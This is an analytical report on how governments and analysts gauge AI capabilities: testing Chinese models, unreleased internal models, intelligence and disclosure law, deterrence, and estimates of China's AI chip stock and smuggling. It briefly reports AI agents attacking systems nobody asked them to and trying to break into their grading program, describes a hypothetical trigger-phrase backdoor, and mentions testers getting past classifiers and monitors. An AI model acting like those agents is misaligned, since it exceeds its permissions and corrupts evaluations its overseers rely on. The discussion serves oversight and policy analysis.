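The need for speed adds to these problems. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report published on Huxiu (2026). The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 took a week and covered only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

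### When the questions have to be secret

An ordinary private test stays private so that developers can't train on it. Tests about weapons are also kept private because the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI measured only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right, so a model that confidently gives useless instructions looks as dangerous as one whose instructions work.

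Checking a model's answers requires someone who knows the correct ones. If a model explains how to make a part of a nuclear weapon, an expert without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether the explanation is correct. An expert who has a clearance could not publicly say that it is correct without confirming a secret. Even a list of test questions could show which steps a government considers difficult.

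Open weights make this kind of testing easier. An agency can copy GLM-5.2 onto a computer with no internet connection, where cleared scientists can question it as they do new American models in the NSA's classified tests. Because the model is public, the agency doesn't need a spy in Beijing to obtain it. The only secret is the government's own knowledge. However, outsiders cannot check the result.

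### What a spy could add

Anyone can try a released model, so clandestine collection can add little about what the model does on ordinary tasks, but it could help uncover behaviour that tests are unlikely to trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, if engineers had trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw a certain phrase, testers could ask it millions of questions without using that phrase, but one of the engineers could tell an intelligence agent what the phrase was.

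Secret sources could also show how a company trained its model, which matters for the adviser's question about next year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a company with less computing power can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Only inventing better methods could take it into the lead. Two companies with the same test scores today could therefore have very different prospects.

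Outsiders disagree about which of these explains China's progress. The House committee concluded that much of it rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges this view. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model might be about as good as expected for its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

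Analysts can count a model's parameters from its weights, but they can't tell how much data the company used, where the data came from or how many training runs failed. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, but gives no figure for GLM-5.2. An engineer or a stolen training log could supply the missing facts, as well as the type of chips used for training, which is disputed in DeepSeek's case.

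Some of the evidence on distillation is in the United States, where AI companies can keep records of which accounts sent their models huge numbers of questions and what the models replied. Those records are proprietary, so the US government could ask the companies for them before it tries to recruit a source at Moonshot.

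## Finding out about AI systems that companies have not released

Outside analysts can test only the models that a company sells or gives away, and in 2026 several of the most striking results came from models they could not access. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. In early November, according to The Quantum Insider, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. Later that month an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills recounted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

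A proof shows that an unreleased model exists, but gives only a rough idea of how good it is. Outsiders can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed, how much computing power the search used or how much the mathematician helped. Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources are anonymous, and some want the companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies discuss how to handle such models and do not dispute the gap.

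Unreleased models can also do damage before any outsider can test them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program grading their work. The models were unreleased, so a risk assessment that waited for release would have come too late.

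### How long models stay inside

Companies have no standard procedure for reporting internal use of their models, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Analysts therefore have to work out from scattered remarks how long companies have a model before releasing it. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to GPT-5 from 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's own staff presumably had it earlier, so the delay was at least four weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also apparently used Claude Opus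 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

Before releasing a model, a company can use it to speed up its own work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that the Astra model had raised the team's productivity so much before its general release that some plans moved forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

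The delays also affect the presidential adviser's comparison with China. The lag of about seven months between American and Chinese models compares release dates. To compare the dates on which each side had a working model, an analyst needs two more numbers:

lag between working models = lag between releases + US delay − Chinese delay

If the American company holds its models for three months before release and the Chinese company holds its models for one, a seven-month lag between public releases means the Chinese company is really nine months behind. If the Chinese company holds its models longer than the American company does, the public lag overstates the American lead. Testing can measure only the lag between releases, though each company knows its own delay.

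In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. A release takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, and little of that helps a company build its next model. Patel also thinks the leading company could earn far more by being first to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, than by selling today's models a little sooner. If progress speeds up, a release delay of the same length keeps more of that progress out of public view. On Epoch AI's index, the American frontier gained 3.5 points every three months at its long-run pace, and about five at its faster pace up to April 2026.

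In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One interviewee predicted that a company would train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. An analyst who tested the cheaper models would then learn only a lower bound on the company's capabilities.

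### Limits on spying at home

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. Under the order, any company incorporated in the United States is a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about US persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general, and only in certain categories, such as public information, information given with consent, and foreign intelligence. Inside the country, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, which would include an American company training a model in San Francisco.

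Other rules block the obvious ways around this. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers and any internal security role. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to intercept an American company's communications inside the country for intelligence purposes, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Order 12333 limits when intelligence officers can join American organisations without revealing whom they work for, so an agency that planted an engineer at OpenAI to report on its next model would almost certainly be breaking the rules. The FBI can investigate a crime or a foreign spy at a laboratory and might learn about unreleased models as a result, but that does not give the government regular information about them.

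These limits come from American law, and British law has no equivalent bar on domestic activities. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a warrant to intercept a British company's communications if national security requires it and a judicial commissioner approves. Chinese intelligence can treat Anthropic as an ordinary foreign target. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says it is safe to assume that China has been monitoring American laboratories, and calls their security "shockingly lax". The Chinese government could therefore know something about an American model that the US government does not.

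### Testing before release

The American government can ask companies for access instead. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with both CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues report that both companies gave government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways to get past the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

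Such tests tend to come near the end of development. The June executive order asks for access 30 days before release, so testers may never see a model that a company does not intend to release. The public also learns little about the process. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

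Political control of the testers is another concern. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that officials at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House also wants an American review before the British institute tests new OpenAI and Anthropic models. Britain would then get its information later, and only after the American government had seen it.

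Two newer arrangements cover more of a model's development. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and after release. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the government might still have to ask for their findings.

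Anthropic has also promised "employee-like" access to outside evaluators who work inside the company, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that this has begun. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. An evaluator who stays for months could notice a model that nobody had submitted for testing. Short visits can also uncover problems. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic invited the evaluators voluntarily, and most of its rivals have made no such promise.

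### What disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a tenth of that. Developers that meet both conditions must publish a safety framework, including how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to others, but not while they keep it inside the company.

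The state receives more information than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests.

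New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' guide to the law, they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Charnock and colleagues count the act among the rules that require periodic private reports. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

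These laws are mainly about risk, so a company can comply without disclosing how well its best unreleased model scores or how much faster its research has become. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering this, because it asks companies to describe how a model "has been used", including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts companies should report about their internal use of models. They suggest reporting benchmark scores, the share of internal computing that goes to these models, how long the models work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators or trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details, and the public would get summaries.

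*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses. The line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so a company could describe a system as research even if its staff use it every day. Legislators also wrote the rules with product releases in mind, but a company may change an internal system every week.

### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover an engineer in another department who merely thinks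 progress is alarmingly fast, or staff who talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did.

Money can discourage employees from speaking out or encourage them to do so. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their vested shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For employees in other countries, Scher suggests asylum that extends to their families.

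### What spies could learn about a foreign company

American agencies have far more freedom to spy on a Chinese company. An intercepted message with internal test scores could show when the company had a working model, which would supply the figure for the Chinese delay in the calculation above. A recruited engineer could explain a training method before outsiders could test anything that used it.

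Early research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish that many operations in under four days. Satellites could not detect such an experiment, so an agency would depend on human sources and intercepted messages. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips, which makes the later stages of research easier to detect.

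The methods Scher lists for enforcing a future ban on some AI research would also work without a ban. Agencies could intercept communications, follow payments for rented chips, watch hiring, and talk to researchers and the people close to them. He estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide, few enough for an agency to narrow down. Getting near them is harder, and Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much more difficult to infiltrate than Western ones because the Chinese state can watch its citizens and companies with fewer restrictions.

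The hardest thing to measure is how much AI is speeding up AI research, even when companies publish figures. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to Liberty. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff put their average productivity gain from one model, Mythos Preview, at four times. Neither number is the speed-up in progress, because some parts of research may go no faster than before. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, then:

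overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that makes the coding four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. An agency studying a Chinese company would therefore find the company's records of how long experiments took and how many chips its AI agents used more useful than an engineer's impression that everything had become much quicker.

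Secret collection doesn't guarantee a warning. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, which inferred that intelligence agencies had not alerted them. The officials' surprise is weak evidence about what the agencies knew, since officials may have ignored a classified warning. But DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online two months earlier for anyone to try, so an attentive reader of public sources would have had some notice.

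### Whether a rapid advance could stay secret

If a company's models became good enough to do most of its research, and it made several years' progress in a few months, fewer people would know than in the past. Hundreds of engineers would once have known, and any of them might have talked. The company could record everything its AI agents did, control what they could access and erase their memories, which human staff would not tolerate. A few scientists could direct thousands of agents while their colleagues worked on ordinary products. The data centres would not necessarily reveal the research, since the company could have built them earlier, and a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether the chips are used to serve customers or do research.

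Companies have a financial reason not to keep their AI systems secret, because a company that releases nothing has little to show customers and investors. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Events in 2026 support them. Anthropic publicised the Riemann proof, Sottiaux praised Astra's effect on the team's work in front of millions of readers, and more than two dozen people talked to Mills. The counter-argument is that a company could support itself by selling weaker models, and that its leaders would stop boasting if they feared regulation or a race with rivals.

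On this evidence, a company would struggle to hide that it had a much better model, but could probably hide how much better it was for some months. An employee who announced that AI progress had suddenly become much faster would sound like many other people making dramatic claims about AI, and would need logs or research results to be convincing. A large gap between a company's computing power and what its customers seem to use would suggest heavy internal use, but to estimate that gap, outsiders would need to know how many requests the company serves and how much computing each one takes, which are also proprietary figures. Under SB 53, an advance that began the day after one quarterly summary could continue for almost three months before the next.

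Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first, so that anyone could test it before it helped to create its successor. Some insiders think the best models are too dangerous to release, but Patel replies that such models are even more dangerous when they are building other models. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which could study the released models in the meantime. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to help with frontier AI research, though outsiders could not then test the models' ability to do that research, which matters most here.

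### Deterrence and hidden progress

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It should deter each side from racing ahead, but only if each can see what the other is doing, which gives governments a further reason to care about hidden advances.

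Arnold doubts that they can, for four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much.
- A breakthrough might come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond.
- Research takes place in many laboratories and at many sites.
- The spying needed to observe a rival could itself cause a crisis, especially since an agent who learns how a model works has also stolen the method.

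Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A government could attack without cause if it misread a buildup of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or lose its chance to respond if it missed a new type of model. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If this is right, governments will base threats on whatever they can see, and poor information makes those threats more dangerous.

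The earlier example of an agent in a power company shows how a secret source could change a government's decision to sabotage an AI project. If the government thinks a missed threat would be 19 times worse than a needless attack, it should act whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 5 per cent, so a public estimate of 10 per cent would already justify sabotage. The agent's silence lowered that estimate to about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the government would call off the attack. But it should rely on that silence only if the agent would have heard about the project in time, and Arnold's point about sudden breakthroughs is a reason to doubt that.

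## Estimating how much computing power a country has

To judge how good a rival's next models could be, an analyst needs to know how many chips the rival can use. No public inventory lists them all, so outsiders estimate the national total by adding four quantities: chips the country bought abroad legally, chips it made, chips smuggled in, and chips abroad that its companies rent over the internet. China is the most closely studied case because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022, and officials want to know how many get through.

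In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, added up the four parts and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count for the whole world is 20 million.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
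| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

### Legal imports, domestic chips and rented chips

Legal imports are the easiest part to count, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD are publicly traded and have to report their sales. Converting the chips into a common unit is harder. China bought almost 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export rules, but these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100. However, the H20 moves data in and out of memory quickly, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for answering users' questions. The total is therefore a better measure of China's ability to train models than of its ability to serve customers.

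The legal total has grown a little since then. Washington began allowing sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this adds roughly 40,000 to the total.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of domestic production. Zakaria used Epoch AI's counts of about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, and took the numbers for smaller manufacturers from company reports. Several of these manufacturers plan to sell shares, so their prospectuses may soon give better figures. The chips may be slower in practice than their specifications suggest. Zakaria counts a 910C as 77 per cent of an H100, but Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap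 ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests by DeepSeek in which it reached about 60 per cent. The lower figure would reduce the total by about 109,000 H100-equivalents.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. Until a new American rule in November 2026, a company could generally rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers as long as neither it nor its parent was headquartered in China. Zakaria started with known clusters, mostly in South-East Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The four big American cloud companies would not tell Zakaria what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

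Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader of the article disagreed, and the objection seems right. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Beijing. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

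Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) is roughly one H100's peak speed in training, so this is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official count uses the same numerical precision. Zakaria's total without the rented chips is reassuringly close at 1.8 million, though the Chinese count may leave out smuggled chips.

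More recent estimates are higher, partly because China keeps acquiring chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total for 2026 at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site. It expects almost all the growth in rented capacity, from 1 million to 2.8 million, to come in that year.

### Checking the total against demand

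Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino tried to estimate the same total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. The calculation in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so these services need about 431,000 installed.
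3. Training needs another 128,000. Corvino started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added half again for suspected underreporting, and scaled the result up to about 20 developers.
4. Many other chips are in transit, newly installed or held in reserve. Corvino assumes that only 20 per cent of the whole stock is in use.

In one line:

total stock = (237,000 / 0.55 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

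The two analysts compared their answers only after finishing. Corvino's article quotes the supply estimate as about 2.7 million, slightly below Zakaria's published total.

Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the demand estimate depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. Corvino chose it from conversations and from the range that other people use, and considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible. The total is 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. Choosing 15 or 25 per cent would have been just as easy to defend, but the total would have been 3.7 million or 2.2 million, and the estimates would not have agreed so closely.

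Corvino also seems to count some idle chips twice. The article defines the 20 per cent as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the roughly 559,000 chips from the first three steps already include chips waiting for the next request or training run. The number in use at any moment is closer to 271,000, and dividing that by 20 per cent gives a total of less than 1.4 million.

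The two estimates may not cover the same chips. More than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent, while Corvino's last step is about chips that China has bought.

Still, the comparison makes a very large error less likely. If Zakaria had found 20 million chips, Corvino would have struggled to explain what they were all used for. Both analysts claim only that the estimate is probably within a factor of ten of the true figure, and Corvino accepts that the two estimates may both be wrong and match only by luck.

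### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power inside China. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with it would raise the national total to just over 3 million.

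A chip smuggled into China must first leave a legitimate supply chain outside the country, which Epoch calls diversion. It is then sold or passed on to a user inside China, which Epoch calls resale. Epoch made two estimates of the quantity of smuggled chips, one from the evidence on each step.

Epoch listed 12 alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia audited it in 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of its chips.

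Epoch then reduced these numbers, because an allegation may be false and a diverted chip may never reach China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also took about 20 per cent off the whole list for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divided by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to public notice:

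total smuggling = known smuggling / detection rate

The table shows how much depends on that rate. The middle column uses the full 282,000. The last column uses about 153,000, which roughly allows for Epoch's discounts by counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips, then subtracting the 20 per cent.

| Detection rate | Total with every allegation counted in full | Total after rough discounts |
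|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

For a fixed number of known cases, a detection rate of 10 per cent gives an estimated total eight times as large as a rate of 80 per cent does. This simplifies Epoch's method, which used thousands of simulations that also varied the discounts. But Epoch's result for diversion, a median of 530,000 with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, is close to the last column, so the detection rate probably accounts for most of the interval's width.

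Epoch's main text gives the likely range of the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. Epoch probably used the footnote's range in its model. It uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in its calculation, and the median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's endpoints. This is 24.5 per cent for a range of 10 to 60, exactly the median in the footnote, but would be 28 per cent for a range of 10 to 80.

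For both ranges, Epoch was guided by estimates that the authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud, rather than by data on chip smuggling. It expects to see a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover years of earlier deals. That is reasonable, but these investigations don't reveal the deals of smugglers who have never been caught.

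Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, though its reporters spoke to only 25, and The New York Times found nearly 100, though its reporters spoke to only 11. Epoch's range for that year is 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Around the middle of both ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year, and a few very large sellers could make the total much higher. Epoch also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

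Epoch got its final estimate by averaging simulated results from the two methods. Averaging narrows the interval because an overestimate from one method often offsets an underestimate from the other. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both methods rely on journalists, who may all miss the same kind of smuggler. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

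The similarity between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's numbers is also less significant than it seems, because both drew on the same estimate by the Center for a New American Security. It estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

Newly discovered cases can also distort the estimate. If investigators uncover a scheme that moved 100,000 chips and the analyst keeps the detection rate at 25 per cent, the estimated total rises by 400,000, although nobody has smuggled another chip. The analyst should usually raise the detection rate as well, because a larger share of the smuggling is now known. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

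The evidence since April is mixed. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more Megaspeed warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Removing Megaspeed from the rough calculation above would lower the total from 610,000 to about 430,000. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Two people who know a Megaspeed executive also told The Information that the executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch's median of 466,000 smuggled chips, though Epoch may have already counted some of them.

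### What trade records can show

Customs records can point to chip smuggling even when no one is caught. The exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment, so analysts can compare the two entries. Juniewicz did this for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

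Smuggling would explain why Malaysia's record of exports is low but China's record of imports is not. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide a shipment of restricted chips, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025. The buyer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it paid for about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of Epoch's median of 660,000. An analyst should not add the two figures, because many of the same chips could be counted in both. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, were supposed to be in Malaysian data centres.

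The mismatch could also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them. A server made in Malaysia and sold legally through Singapore could therefore appear as a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

Smugglers can also defeat the comparison by giving the exporting and importing countries the same false description, because the two countries' figures for servers will then match. If only the exporter's description is false, the figures will differ. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

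Sudden changes in trade are harder still to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million the year before that. Malaysia might have been building data centres or sending the machines on to other countries. Even if the machines stayed in Malaysian data centres, Chinese companies may be renting them, so they could still add to the computing power available to China.

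Searching for individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments come to less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

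A chip buyer's paperwork can occasionally identify a larger company that uses the chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers also found signs of the restricted chips in the models themselves. Such traces may show which type of chip a developer used, but not how many it had or who owned them.

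### Huawei's disputed output

In June 2025 the US government gave its own figure for part of the Chinese total when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), he also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

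It was also unclear what the number meant. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had earlier said that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, which TrendForce (2025) described as chips "such as those used in AI training or smartphones". According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, a congressman asked Kessler whether this was a formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei or the whole country. Kessler replied that the government's assessment covered production capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips.

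Outside estimates were higher. Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 of the 910B and 910C in 2025. They thought it might miss the target because fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, reportedly worked. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC's most advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if they made nothing else. This is an upper limit, since SMIC also has to supply other products, such as phone chips.

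The later counts that Zakaria used make the official figure look much too low. They put the total since the start of 2024 at about 1.25 million Ascend chips. Subtracting 200,000 for 2024 leaves more than a million for 2025 and the first months of 2026, over five times Kessler's maximum.

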